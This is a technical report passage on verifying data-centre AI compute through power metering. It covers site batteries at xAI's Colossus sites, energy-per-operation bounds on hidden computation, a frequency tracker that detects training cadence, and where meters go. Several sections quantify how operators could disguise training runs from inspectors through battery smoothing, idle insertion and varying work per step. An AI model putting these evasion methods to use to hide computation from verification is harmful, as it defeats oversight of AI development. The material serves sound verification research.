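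By May 2025, Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis site, had 150 MW of grid power and 150 MW of Tesla Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) gives outages and demand response as their purpose. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also describe them as xAI's way of handling the power swings of AI training. Their power rating matched the whole grid supply, which is far more than smoothing those swings requires. However, that rating is uncertain, because Cleanview lists 168 Megapacks and 324 MW for the same month.

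The battery at Colossus 2 is much larger. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 Megapacks in a satellite image from July 2026. Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) puts the implied capacity at about 2.8 gigawatt-hours (GWh), whereas a company representative told TVA's board it was 3.3 GWh. The site must be able to leave TVA's system for up to four hours on request. In August the battery was not yet connected to TVA's grid. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), Musk wrote on 29 November that a new 500-kilovolt link would add almost 1 GW of supply, but TVA had given no figure.

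Vaidhynathan and colleagues tested how demand response affects the grid reading. They connected a real power controller to a simulated data centre with an 81 MW, 324 MWh battery. When the utility asked for 35 MW, the battery supplied it within five seconds and the grid draw fell by the same amount, while the computing and cooling loads continued as before. Half an hour later, the battery switched from discharging to recharging at 15 MW. An inspector watching only the grid meter would have recorded a fall of 35 MW and then a jump of 50 MW, neither caused by a change in computation.

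The opposite can also happen. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a Tesla proposal in which the site battery would start charging when a data centre's backup system disconnects it from the grid. The charging would imitate the missing load and protect the grid from a sudden drop in demand. The grid meter would then show normal consumption even though the computers were no longer using grid power.

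### Billing meters and fast recorders

Billing meters for large customers typically record the energy used in each 15- or 30-minute interval. These intervals are much too long to show a training cadence, whether or not the site has a battery. A 15-minute interval contains 900 one-second cycles, and their highs and lows average out. At a site with a 30 MW swing, an incomplete cycle at the end of the interval could add at most about 8 kW to the average.

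Grid operators also use faster instruments. Phasor measurement units, which track oscillations on the grid, typically report 30 or 60 times a second. Disturbance recorders sample voltage and current thousands of times a second, but usually keep only a short record around each disturbance. Either could resolve a one-second cycle if it recorded continuously at the site's grid connection. An inspector who wants more than energy totals therefore needs to install a fast recorder or get access to an existing one. Whoever controls the utility's own meter could also tamper with it, which is a separate problem.

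### What a capable battery removes

When the load at the 100 MW example site alternates between 85 and 115 MW once a second, a site battery that responds fast enough, or whose controller has the job schedule in advance, holds the grid draw at 100 MW.

A faster meter or better software does not help here, because the power at the grid connection is steady and the current contains no pattern to recover. A fast recorder could pick up the short spikes left when a battery reacts late, but an inspector cannot count on seeing them if the operator has tuned the controls.

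A meter at the grid connection still gives a usable energy total, because the operator must replace whatever energy the battery supplies. Lu and colleagues require the battery to end their operating schedule with the charge it had at the start. Even without this requirement, the battery can shift the total only by its capacity plus its losses. For a 2.8 GWh battery, that changes a thirty-day average by at most 3.9 MW, apart from losses. An unmetered 100 MW generator running for the same thirty days would supply 72 GWh, about 26 times the battery's capacity.

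A site with a large battery may still show the cadence at the grid connection. NVIDIA notes that few AI sites have run batteries in these roles long enough to establish how well they perform. The five-second response in the test by Vaidhynathan and colleagues is fast enough for demand response but too slow to smooth a one-second cycle. However, a battery's inverters can react much faster than the supervisory controller that commands them, so an inspection regime cannot rely on operators choosing slow controls.

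### Why a joule does not buy a fixed amount of computation

If the energy total survives, the inspector still has to work out how much computation it paid for. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues derive the energy cost of an operation from the physics of switching circuits:

$$r = \alpha\,\frac{C}{N_{\text{op}}}\,V^2.$$

$C$ is the total electrical capacitance of the chip's logic, $\alpha$ is the fraction of it that switches in a clock cycle, $N_{\text{op}}$ is the number of operations completed per cycle, and $V$ is the supply voltage. The clock speed cancels out because a faster clock raises the power and the rate of operations by the same factor. In practice, chips raise their voltage at higher clock speeds, so the operator's choice of clock speed still affects the energy per operation.

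To find out how widely $r$ varies, the team ran the same matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory location. Number format had the largest effect, changing $r$ by a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of 1.88. Multiplying zeros takes little energy because few circuits switch, whereas values with alternating bit patterns can force every bit of an input to flip at each step. Memory location changed $r$ by only 4%, though the team expects a larger effect in programs that spend most of their time moving data.

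Energy use ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for 8-bit integers with every value zero to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers with alternating bits. The same energy total could therefore correspond to amounts of computation that differ by a factor of 25. The true range is probably wider, because the team could not set the clock on the computing platform. They estimate that voltage could add another factor of about 1.5.

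### Two limits on hidden work

Kimpson and colleagues define a bound, $\beta$, as the largest amount of undeclared computation that the energy total cannot rule out. They express it as a fraction of what the machine could do in the declared number format if it ran at full capacity for the whole period. The calculation assumes that the meter's readings can be trusted and that the declared work actually ran. A power meter cannot confirm that the declared work ran, so the inspector would need another way to check.

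Let $h$ be the fraction of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. One limit on hidden work is energy. In the earlier formula for hidden work, a declared operation costs between $r_{\text{lo}}$ and $r_{\text{hi}}$ and a hidden one at least $r_{\text{hidden}}$. Dividing that formula by the machine's capacity over the period gives

$$\beta_{\text{energy}} = s\,h + b,\qquad s=\frac{r_{\text{hi}}-r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}},\qquad b=\frac{\Delta P_0}{r_{\text{hidden}}\,F_{\max}}.$$

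$F_{\max}$ is the machine's peak speed in the declared format, and $\Delta P_0$ is the uncertainty in its overhead power.

The other limit is machine time. Hidden work has to fit into the fraction $1-h$ that the declared work leaves free, so

$$\beta_{\text{capacity}} = (1-h)\,\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one. An A100 has a published peak of 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit floating-point numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. For 16-bit declared work and 8-bit hidden work, $\gamma$ is therefore 2.

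Hidden work must satisfy both limits. Since one rises with $h$ and the other falls, the operator's best choice is normally the utilisation at which they meet. Setting them equal gives

$$\beta^* = \gamma\,\frac{s+b}{s+\gamma}.$$

### Reproducing the worst case of 1.16

The calculation needs three measurements. The team assumed that the inspector can confirm that the declared work uses 16-bit numbers, which narrows the energy estimate from a 25-fold range to 1.10–2.19 picojoules.

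To measure the overhead, they recorded the card's idle power in states from cold to just after a heavy job. The readings ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. Allowing a 5% meter error in each direction widened the spread to 41.2 watts.

The team estimated the energy used by each hidden operation from a series of ten-second windows, each containing the same declared work, a varying amount of hidden work on zeros, and idle time to fill the rest. The slope of energy against hidden operations was 0.53 picojoules per operation for 8-bit work, and the team used the lower confidence limit of 0.51. The slope is lower than the 0.786 picojoules in the earlier experiment because it excludes power that the card would have drawn anyway.

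With these values,

$$s=\frac{2.19-1.10}{0.51}=2.14,\qquad b=\frac{41.2}{0.51\times 312}=0.26,$$

$$\beta^*=2\times\frac{2.14+0.26}{2.14+2}=1.16.$$

(The trillions in $F_{\max}$ cancel the trillionths in the picojoules.) The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the machine. Hidden work could then fill the remaining 58% of the time at double speed, which gives 2 × 0.58 = 1.16. At that utilisation, the energy total does not rule out anything the hardware could physically do.

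The figure is somewhat conservative. It is calculated with the hidden work running at the published peak speed, which real programs rarely reach. At the speeds the team's own programs achieved, the result would be 0.91. The calculation also relies on one schedule combining the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, and nobody has shown that a real chip can do all three at once.

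Other choices make the analysis less cautious. The team read energy from the card's own counter, tested only one GPU model, and never varied the voltage. An operator who controls the clock could widen the range of energy used per operation and perhaps run hidden operations with less energy.

### What the 0.66, 0.41 and 0.059 assume

The 0.66 figure assumes that the hidden work also uses 16-bit numbers. Kimpson and colleagues consider this reasonable if the aim is to train a frontier model, because they do not think 8-bit integer training is a viable way to do it. Each hidden operation then uses at least 0.76 picojoules and runs no faster than a declared one. The worst case now occurs at 34% utilisation, and hidden work can still fill all the remaining time.

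The 0.41 result comes from an experiment in which the team tried to cheat. In the honest version, an A100 ran a fixed number of 16-bit multiplications on values that take a lot of energy to multiply, then idled until the end of a ten-second window. In the cheating version, it ran the same number on values that take less energy and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. The team counted the cheat as undetected if its total energy stayed below the honest average plus three standard deviations.

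With declared work at 10% of the machine's capacity, the cheat hid 19% of capacity. With declared work at 21.6%, it hid 41%, while the formula allows 72%. Above roughly 24%, the team's programs were too slow to fit everything into the window, so a more skilled operator might do better. These results assume that the inspector knows the number format and the number of declared operations but not the values.

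Lowering the bound to 0.059 requires several extra powers for the inspector and several assumptions. The inspector first re-runs the declared work on trusted hardware to learn how much energy it should have used. Kimpson and colleagues assume that this leaves an uncertainty of 0.05 picojoules per operation, slightly more than the differences they found between A100s of the same model. With that uncertainty, the bound falls to 0.34. If the two machines came from different manufacturers and the uncertainty were 0.2 picojoules, the bound would be about 0.54.

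Re-running the work helps only if the inspector knows the clock speed and voltage the operator used. Otherwise the bound stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing the clock is ready to deploy. An antenna beside the rack might eventually make this possible.

The largest remaining reduction comes from restricting what the hidden work can be. The 0.51-picojoule operations multiply zeros, which is useless to a cheat. The team therefore measured two versions of a transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model, on real text. The version that used less energy needed at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, which lowers the bound to 0.071. A card that is busy throughout also cannot have the overhead of a cold one, which reduces the overhead uncertainty to 31.3 watts and the bound to 0.059. The bound would no longer hold if an operator found a form of useful computation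 that took less energy per operation.

### Cooling, conversion and the battery's charge

All these figures describe a single card, but a grid meter also records cooling and conversion losses, and the inspector knows neither exactly. Suppose a 400-watt card gets its power through equipment that is between 77% and 85% efficient, the range given earlier. The conversion losses are then uncertain by about 49 watts. If cooling could add between 15% and 30% of the card's power, that is another 60 watts of uncertainty. Together with the card's own 41 watts, the unknown overhead is about 150 watts per accelerator.

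The table uses this assumed 150 watts in the formula instead of the measured overhead, so the last column is only an illustration.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | $\beta^*$ for one card | $\beta^*$ with 150 W of unknown overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Declared number format | 1.16 | 1.49 |
| Also: hidden work uses 16-bit numbers | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Declared format, and declared work re-run at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 0.99 |
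| Also: hidden work resembles the measured transformer blocks | 0.071 | 0.21 |
| Also: the card is never cold | 0.059 | 0.21 |

The extra overhead raises the worst case by less than a third but more than triples the best case. Once the inspector has established how much power the declared work uses, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from overhead. Re-running declared work is therefore much less useful if the only power reading comes from the grid connection.

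The bound uses only total energy, so smoothing does not affect it, but the battery's charge does. Without charge readings, the inspector has to allow for the possibility that the real battery emptied over a period when an honest site's battery could have filled, so the uncertainty is twice the capacity. For a 400 MWh battery at a site with 83,000 accelerators, this is about 13 watts per accelerator over thirty days, which would raise the bound from 1.16 to 1.20. Over a single day it is about 400 watts, and the formula gives its maximum of 2, which means the whole site could run hidden 8-bit work for a day without exceeding the permitted total.

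A real site may be worse than these examples suggest. Kimpson and colleagues leave the bound for a facility with many devices as an open problem, because the operator can choose how to divide the declared work among chips and number formats.

### What the total can still rule out

The grid meter is more useful for setting an upper limit on computation than for measuring it. To set the limit, the inspector assumes that every joule went into computing. Unknown cooling and conversion losses don't invalidate this limit, because they can only lower the true figure.

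The research group Epoch AI quotes a company filing that gives about 210 MW of electrical power for computing with roughly 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors at Colossus 2, or 1.9 kilowatts each. If a site with the same hardware averaged 50 MW over a month, at most about 26,000 processors could have run continuously at 1.9 kilowatts each. An operator could run more processors by limiting the power each one draws, so a firm upper limit on their number has to be based on the lowest power at which they can do useful work.

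An upper limit on operations avoids this difficulty. A site that averages 10 MW for thirty days uses 2.6 × 10^13 joules. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the lowest figure measured on the A100, that is enough energy for at most 5 × 10^25 operations. A site of A100s with this reading could not have completed a training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, within the month. At 100 MW the limit rises to 5 × 10^26, so the reading would not rule out such a run. Newer chips need less energy per operation, so the inspector would have to measure the lowest energy per operation for each chip model on site.

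The ceiling is most useful where an agreement requires a site to stay shut or run well below capacity. If the inspector has metered every grid feed and generator, an operator can make a working site look idle only until its battery runs out.

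## Meters inside the site, between the battery and the racks

A meter on the load side of a site battery records the computers' power before the battery smooths it. At the 100 MW example site, this meter would show the 30 MW swing that the battery hides from the grid meter. How much this helps the inspector depends on which other energy stores lie between the meter and the chips.

### Switchgear, hall feeders and rows

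An inspector could put meters on the outgoing breakers of the main switchgear, on the feeders that supply each hall, or at the panels that supply a row of racks. The table applies to sites where the battery has its own breaker at the main switchgear.

| Metering point | Stores upstream | Stores downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing breaker at the main switchgear | Site battery | Batteries of the uninterruptible supply, rack stores, board capacitors |
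| Hall feeder, before the uninterruptible supply | Site battery | Batteries of the uninterruptible supply, rack stores, board capacitors |
| Hall feeder, after the uninterruptible supply | Site battery, batteries of the uninterruptible supply | Rack stores, board capacitors |
| Row distribution | Site battery, batteries of the uninterruptible supply | Rack stores, board capacitors |

The uninterruptible power supply can also smooth the load. It converts incoming alternating current to direct current and back again, with its battery connected between the two conversions, so its input can stay steady while its output follows the racks' demand. Mughees and colleagues recommend using the uninterruptible supply to absorb the fastest fluctuations and the site battery to absorb longer ones. At a site that followed this advice, a meter between the site battery and the uninterruptible supply would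 miss the cadence.

It is unclear how many sites will do this. Song and colleagues cite one study that found smoothing with an uninterruptible power supply cost-effective, and another that found such batteries are in use for less than 0.1% of their working lives. But these batteries typically hold only minutes of energy, and Lyu, Du and colleagues (2026) say in *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* that they are not meant for sustained, repeated smoothing. An inspector who cannot rule out such smoothing should meter the output of the uninterruptible power supply, or the rows beyond it.

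If a site distributes power as direct current, its batteries and racks could share one line. The meters would then have to be on the branches from that line to the racks.

### The simulated facility

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a facility-level meter, rather than one on a chip, can reveal a training run. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. In the simulation, one large job takes 90% of the AI load, four small training runs share another 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt an existing model to a particular task, share the last 5%.

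The large job is a training run in half of the simulations and inference in the other half. Both halves include the small jobs, so the detector has to find the large training run rather than any sign of training. The team generated 200 five-minute traces of each kind, with 20 readings a second.

The simulated power draw of inference consists of random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 cycles a second, a slower variation in their strength, and short pulses when the servers read new prompts. Within the range of frequencies that the detector searches, inference power fluctuates more than training power, but its fluctuations are spread across the range instead of concentrated near a single frequency, as they are in training.

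The training cadence varies gradually. Each step starts at a frequency close to the previous step's, and the frequency stays correlated over about 50 steps. The team varied the typical size of this variation from zero to 1.5 cycles a second, which is as large as the fastest cadence in the model.

### Following a line that moves

Standard tests for a periodic signal look for a peak at one frequency over the whole trace. If the frequency drifts, the peak spreads out. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a Viterbi tracker, a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a faint signal as its frequency changes.

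The tracker cuts the trace into 16-second frames, each overlapping the next by half, which gives 36 frames in five minutes. For each frame, it calculates the power at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, spaced 0.0625 apart. It then divides each value by the frame's median and takes the natural logarithm. The result, $L_j(k)$, measures how far frequency $k$ stands out in frame $j$. A frequency at the median power scores 0, and one at 2.7 times the median scores 1.

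The tracker then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. A path earns the score of every frequency it passes through and loses one point for each step up or down between frames:

$$V=\frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}L_j(k_j)-\sum_{j=2}^{N}|k_j-k_{j-1}|\right].$$

Here $N$ is the number of frames. If the cadence moves from 0.9 to 1.025 cycles a second between two frames, a path that follows it loses two points, which is worthwhile if the line is bright enough. In inference, bright spots appear at unrelated frequencies from frame to frame, so a path through all of them loses most of the points it gains.

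The tracker always finds a best path, even in pure noise, so it needs a score threshold. The team set it at about 0.91, which only 1% of the inference traces exceeded. One inference trace they show in detail scored 0.73.

With this threshold, the tracker detected every training run when the cadence wandered by up to 0.4 cycles a second, 99% at 0.8 and 96% at 1.5. A conventional test for a fixed peak caught 98% of runs with a steady cadence, but only 59% with a wander of 0.1 cycles a second and 23% with a wander of 0.4. A near-optimal benchmark test, which used the exact average spectra of training and inference, caught every run. No real inspector would have those spectra, but the tracker detected nearly as many runs without them.

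### How fast the meter has to be

Most meters report an average over some window rather than an instantaneous value. If the window lasts $\tau$ seconds, the share of a fluctuation at frequency $f$ that survives the averaging is

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f\tau)}{\pi f\tau}\right|.$$

With one cycle a second and a one-second window, $f\tau$ is 1 and the sine of $\pi$ is zero. Each window contains exactly one full cycle, wherever it starts, so every reading at the example site would be 100 MW.

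| Averaging window | Left of 0.5 cycles a second | Left of 1 cycle a second | Left of 1.5 cycles a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | nearly 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 0.25 s | 97% | 90% | 78% |
| 0.5 s | 90% | 64% | 30% |
| 1 s | 64% | 0% | 21% |
| 2 s | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The simulations agree with the formula. The tracker still detected 94% of runs with a half-second window and 32% with a one-second window. It detected some runs with the longer window because their cadence is far enough from one cycle a second.

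The meter also has to report often enough. Detection stayed close to 100% at two readings a second, fell to 33% at one reading a second, and was no better than chance at one reading every two seconds.

A meter that takes two readings a second can represent frequencies only up to one cycle a second, and many training runs have a faster cadence. A cadence of 1.3 cycles a second shows up as a false line at 0.7, just as a wheel in a film can seem to turn at the wrong speed. The tracker can still use the false line, but many meters filter out fast fluctuations before sampling to prevent this effect, and they would remove the cadence. The result at two readings a second therefore doesn't hold for those meters when the cadence is above one cycle a second. A meter with a sharp filter of this kind needs about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

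The meter therefore needs to take at least two readings a second, or 3.4 with a filter, and average over no more than half a second. Precision matters much less than speed because the workloads' own fluctuations were far stronger than the noise the team assumed, which was about 0.5% of the average reading.

### When the operator tries to hide

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of disguising a run, at 46 settings in all. Some methods disturb the timing of the training steps, some change the cadence or shape of the power cycle, and some mix the run with other work. The tracker still detected at least 95% of runs at 43 of the 46 settings.

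Two of the exceptions insert idle time. The more effective one hid 24% of the five-minute windows but made training take 2.6 times as long. The third varies the work in each step by extreme amounts, which hid 55% of the windows without slowing the chips. In a separate test, a different form of the same strategy hid 73%.

Varying the work has another cost: the model learns less from each operation. To a good approximation, a training step on a batch of size $B$ makes a fraction

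$$\frac{B}{B+B_{\text{noise}}}$$

of the progress it would make with unlimited data, where $B_{\text{noise}}$ depends on the model and the stage of training. In the team's test model $B_{\text{noise}}$ was about 14 units of data and a normal step used 8. A step on 80 units would use ten times as much data but make only 2.3 times as much progress.

The team measured the extra compute by training a 30-million-parameter language model with and without the disguise. To match undisguised training, the form that hid 73% of windows needed 93% more compute, and the form that hid 55% needed 267% more. At 93%, a 30-day run would take 58 days on the same chips. Tuning the training settings to suit the disguise reduced the 93% to 81%. The model is tiny by current standards, so the extra compute for a large model could be quite different.

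A real inspector would watch for much longer than five minutes. That makes detection easier, but false alarms also add up: at 1% per window, an honest site would set off about three a day. The team therefore combined the windows. Each one gets a $p$-value, the share of inference windows that would score at least as high, and the test multiplies together the quantities

$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}.$$

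A window in the top 1% multiplies the running total by 5, and an ordinary one can halve it. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, as it would after five consecutive windows in the top 1%. The chance of ever raising a false alarm at an honest site is at most 0.1% if the windows are independent and the reference inference resembles the site's own. In 2,000 simulated days of honest operation, the method raised three false alarms (0.15%), which is consistent with that limit.

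The combined test flagged every run that used the disguise hiding 55% of windows, all within six hours. Of the runs that used the stronger disguise, it flagged 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining 13% had cadences in a certain range, where windows scored almost the same as inference, so they would have escaped however long the inspector watched. The 87% is an average over randomly drawn cadences, so an operator who can choose the cadence may evade detection more often.

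Some of the tracker's perfect scores are also hard to interpret. When the simulated operator shrank the main run's share of the load, the freed share went to the small training and fine-tuning jobs, which have their own cadences, and the tracker may have detected those instead. The test therefore doesn't show how well the tracker would find a small run among a lot of inference. This is a reason to prefer hall meters to a single site meter, because a run that fills one of twenty equal halls makes up 5% of the site's computing but all of that hall's.

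### Simulated data and false alarms

Nobody has tried the detector on a power trace from a real multi-GPU facility. The training half of the simulation has some support, since *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* based its figures on published GPU measurements and reports of oscillations near one cycle a second. But that paper notes that measurements from the newest data centres are not public. The inference half, which Kimpson and colleagues had to build themselves, has less support because they did not check it against measured power. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the 1% figure for false alarms is too low.

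Servers that only read prompts under constant load may repeat the same computation at regular intervals, and so may large batches of automated model tests. The team's own A100 produced a spectral line at 0.31–0.45 cycles a second, which came from the card's power-management system. That line should fade at larger scale because thousands of cards would not be synchronized.

The team tested whether a more sophisticated detector could tell such loads apart by training classifiers on several features of the power trace at once. They then ran five loads that produce no trained model, including a periodic stream of inference requests, a power-controller cycle and a repetitive program unrelated to AI. The classifiers labelled all five as training in at least 97% of cases. A better classifier would not solve this in general, because no analysis of power can separate two loads that draw it in the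 same pattern.

The inspector could list the periodic loads at each site and ignore lines at those frequencies. But this requires access to the equipment, and an operator who knows the list could move the training cadence to a listed frequency. An alarm is therefore better treated as a reason to inspect further than as proof of a violation. The same applies where the rules permit small training runs, because the detector cannot measure how much computation produced the line.

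Asynchronous training, in which groups of chips do not wait for one another at every step, can also escape detection because it may have no common cadence to find. The team tested one such load, a run with large drifts and slips in its timing, and the classifiers caught between 47% and 100% of the traces. That load still had a cadence, so the result is weak evidence about training that has none. An operator could also slow the cadence below the search range by using larger batches, though this would impair learning somewhat. The inspector can respond by extending the range downwards and using longer frames.

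### Partial smoothing

Kimpson and colleagues modelled partial smoothing with filters. They calculated how much a low-pass filter, which weakens fast fluctuations more than slow ones, would reduce the cadence relative to the meter's noise. They tested the detector only on traces passed through a notch filter, which suppresses a limited band of frequencies. A notch that removed half the signal at its centre frequency lowered detection by at most two percentage points. One that removed 90–100% at around 1.0–1.2 cycles a second lowered detection to between 45% and 63%.

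Unlike a notch, a site battery weakens the whole search range, which may be less of a problem for the detector. The tracker compares each frequency with the others in the same frame, so if the battery reduced all of them equally, the line would stand out as much as before.

Lyu and colleagues simulated a 300 MW battery at a data centre whose demand swung by up to 375 MW. The battery cut the largest swing at the site's grid connection to 47 MW and reduced fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second by 95%. Spectral power depends on the square of the amplitude, so it fell by a factor of about 450. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulated facility, the fluctuations surrounding the training line are about 1,000 times stronger than the meter's noise. After the same reduction, they would still be about twice as strong as the noise, so even the grid meter would probably show the cadence. This estimate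 is rough because it ignores cooling and other equipment whose fluctuations the battery does not cancel, and because a battery may weaken some frequencies in the range more than others.

Batteries in use today may smooth power less than this. Lyu and colleagues cite one equipment maker's figure of 40–60% for batteries without fast load-following control. They also cite a deployment in which a battery reduced power variability by 70%.

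### Full flattening

Lyu and colleagues' battery cancelled the fluctuations completely when it received its measurements without delay. Kimpson and colleagues did not model such an energy store, so their detection rates do not apply to it. They suggest countering one by placing a meter either downstream of the store or on the store itself.

A meter between the battery and the racks lets the detector work as it would at a site without a battery. Such a meter is also practical, because a battery used to smooth the site's power draw may need one itself. In Lyu and colleagues' design, a meter at the input of the uninterruptible power supply continuously measures the load current and sends the readings to the battery's controller, which has the battery offset the fluctuations. A delay of about 10 milliseconds spoiled the smoothing until the team added a prediction of the current. This sensor is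 far faster than the inspector needs. The inspector could not rely on the operator's sensor, but could install another on the same cable.

Where the cooling plant has its own feeders, hall meters also exclude most of its power use. Kimpson and colleagues derived a limit on hidden computation from energy totals, and excluding cooling removes some of the uncertainty about overhead in that limit. The uncertainty about the energy used per operation remains.

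The main drawback is the number of meters needed. A site like Meta's has about 60 main switchboards, and an operator could move a run to any hall that lacks a meter. If the smoothing happens inside the racks, none of these positions is close enough to the chips.

### A meter on the battery

A battery may need only one meter, on the cable that connects it to the rest of the site. At a site without generators, the battery supplies or absorbs the difference between the load and the grid power. If the grid power is flat, the battery's power is therefore the load minus a constant. The detector subtracts the average, so it would give the same result on the battery's cable as on the cables to the racks. If the battery removes only part of the cadence from the grid power, only that part appears on the battery's cable.

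If the battery smooths only part of the load's cadence, part of the cadence appears at each meter. Adding the grid and battery readings recovers the load in every case, which also limits how the operator can disguise the battery's behaviour. If the operator makes the battery add random fluctuations to hide the regular ones, the random fluctuations also appear at the grid meter and cancel when the inspector adds the two readings. The two meters' clocks need to agree fairly closely for this to work. If they differ by 10 milliseconds, about 6% of a battery power fluctuation with a one-second period remains in the sum.

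The sum equals the load only if every store and generator has a meter. A hidden store or a cable that bypasses the meters would make the sum wrong.

Even a declared store can consist of several devices. In the simulation by Mohammadi and colleagues, the controller splits the load into a slow part and a fast part. The supercapacitor mostly handles the regular oscillation, charging and discharging with every cycle, while the battery handles slower changes. An inspector who metered only the battery could miss the oscillation, even though the battery is by far the larger device. Ko, Zhu and Shim (2025), in *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor*, propose a similar pair, connected to the grid at the same point as the data centre. If the two devices share a cable, a single meter on it is enough, but otherwise each device needs its own.

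### A battery that also serves the grid

Kimpson and colleagues don't discuss what happens when the battery is used for more than smoothing. According to Mughees and colleagues, a smoothing battery can support the grid's frequency and voltage, in addition to the backup, peak reduction and demand response already described. The meter on the battery's cable then records the sum of the power flows for all these uses.

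Most of these battery uses are too slow to interfere with the detector. Peak reduction and demand response change the battery's power every few minutes or hours, at frequencies well below the detector's range. A sudden start or stop briefly affects all frequencies, but it falls within at most two of the 36 frames. Lyu and colleagues' controller is designed to separate the timescales, with one part following fast changes in the load and another correcting the battery's average output, measured with a time constant of five seconds. Voltage support mainly uses reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the battery without delivering energy, and the inspector's meter can record it separately.

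Frequency support is harder to distinguish from training. The battery supplies more power when the grid's frequency falls and less when it rises, and may respond within a fraction of a second. In large grids, distant groups of generators also naturally swing against each other at 0.1–1 cycles a second, a range that largely overlaps with the training cadence. A battery that responds to such an oscillation could produce a narrow line at a site that runs only inference.

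Suppose a 300 MW battery moves to full power when the frequency of a 60-hertz grid changes by 1%, or 0.6 hertz. If the grid frequency oscillated by 0.01 hertz, the battery's output would rise and fall by 5 MW. That is too small to hide a large run, because the training load in Lyu and colleagues' simulation fluctuates by much more. But the detector responds to how much a fluctuation stands out from the rest of the site's load, so 5 MW could be enough to cause a false alarm at a site where the load is otherwise steady.

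The inspector can check for this by measuring the grid's frequency somewhere outside the operator's control, since the frequency is nearly the same over a wide area. The inspector can then use the battery's agreed settings to calculate how much power the battery should have supplied for frequency support at each moment, and subtract that from the reading. The remainder is the battery's response to the site's own load. An operator who attributed a training cadence to frequency support would have to show a matching oscillation in the grid's frequency.

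Training can itself cause such an oscillation. In Mohammadi and colleagues' simulation without storage, a 20 MW cadence made the grid's frequency swing between about 59.85 and 60.15 hertz. Subtracting the battery's expected response could then remove part of the evidence of training. Adding the grid and battery readings also avoids this problem, because the battery's service to the grid cancels out. When the battery supplies an extra 5 MW to support the grid, the site draws 5 MW less from the grid.

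Britain already requires measurements of this kind from some batteries. Providers of Dynamic Containment, a service in which batteries react within moments to a fault on the grid, must sample their data 20 times a second, according to Energy-Storage.news' *How batteries play into ‘extremely precise’ Dynamic Containment*. Kimpson and colleagues assumed the same rate in most of their tests, and it is ten times the minimum. Guidance from NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, covers metering for batteries that provide such services while sharing a site with other equipment. The operator of a site with such a battery would already have equipment fast enough to record the cadence, but an inspector would still need a separate meter to trust the readings.

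## Meters at the rack

A meter "at the rack" can measure either the incoming supply from the building to the rack's power shelves or the direct current that the shelves pass on to the servers. In older racks, the two differ by little more than the power supplies' conversion losses of 4–6%. Newer power shelves contain capacitors between these two points, so the incoming supply can hold steady while the servers' power rises and falls.

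### The same rack with and without capacitors

NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* reports a test that isolates the effect of these capacitors. Engineers instrumented a power shelf in a GB200 rack that was training a Megatron language model. They compared the older type of power supply with a new type that stores energy in capacitors. The new type was developed for the GB300 NVL72, a later rack of 72 GPUs.

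With the older supplies, the incoming power fluctuated with the rack's consumption. With the new ones, most of these fluctuations disappeared, and peak incoming power was 30% lower. Spikes remained on the direct-current side. The servers and the rack's internal wiring can tolerate rapid changes in power, so the capacitors smooth only what the rack draws from outside. Mughees and colleagues describe the workloads as identical and the GPUs' power profile as unchanged.

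NVIDIA published the test to promote a product, and the test covers one shelf and one workload. But it used real equipment, whereas most of the evidence on smoothing with site batteries comes from simulations.

### How far 65 joules go

The new supplies store 65 joules per GPU in capacitors that fill about half of each supply's volume. Suppose a GPU draws 1,400 watts at its peak and 30% less while it communicates, a swing of 420 watts. If each cycle lasts one second, with equal time at each level, the formula for flattening a regular cycle gives 420 watts × 1 second × 0.25 = 105 joules, which is more than the capacitors hold.

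The frequency of the swings therefore matters as much as their size. The table assumes that all 65 joules are usable and that the controller spreads them evenly over the cycle.

| Cadence (cycles a second) | Energy needed per GPU | Swing left on the incoming side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 210 J | 290 W |
| 1 | 105 J | 160 W |
| 1.5 | 70 J | 30 W |
| 2 | 53 J | None |

If a controller instead held the incoming power flat for as long as possible, the capacitors would fill or empty partway through each phase. At one cycle a second, they would go from empty to full in 0.31 seconds, and the full power swing would appear on the incoming side for the remaining 0.19 seconds of the half-cycle.

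The same arithmetic suggests that the power peaks in NVIDIA's test were short. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, or roughly 1,670 watts per GPU. To cut a peak of that size by 30%, the capacitors must supply 500 watts per GPU, and at that rate 65 joules last 0.13 seconds. *EasyRider*, the paper on damping power swings, gives a shorter limit of 0.06 seconds for the GB300's capacitors. 65 joules would last about that long if each GPU's power changed by 1,080 watts.

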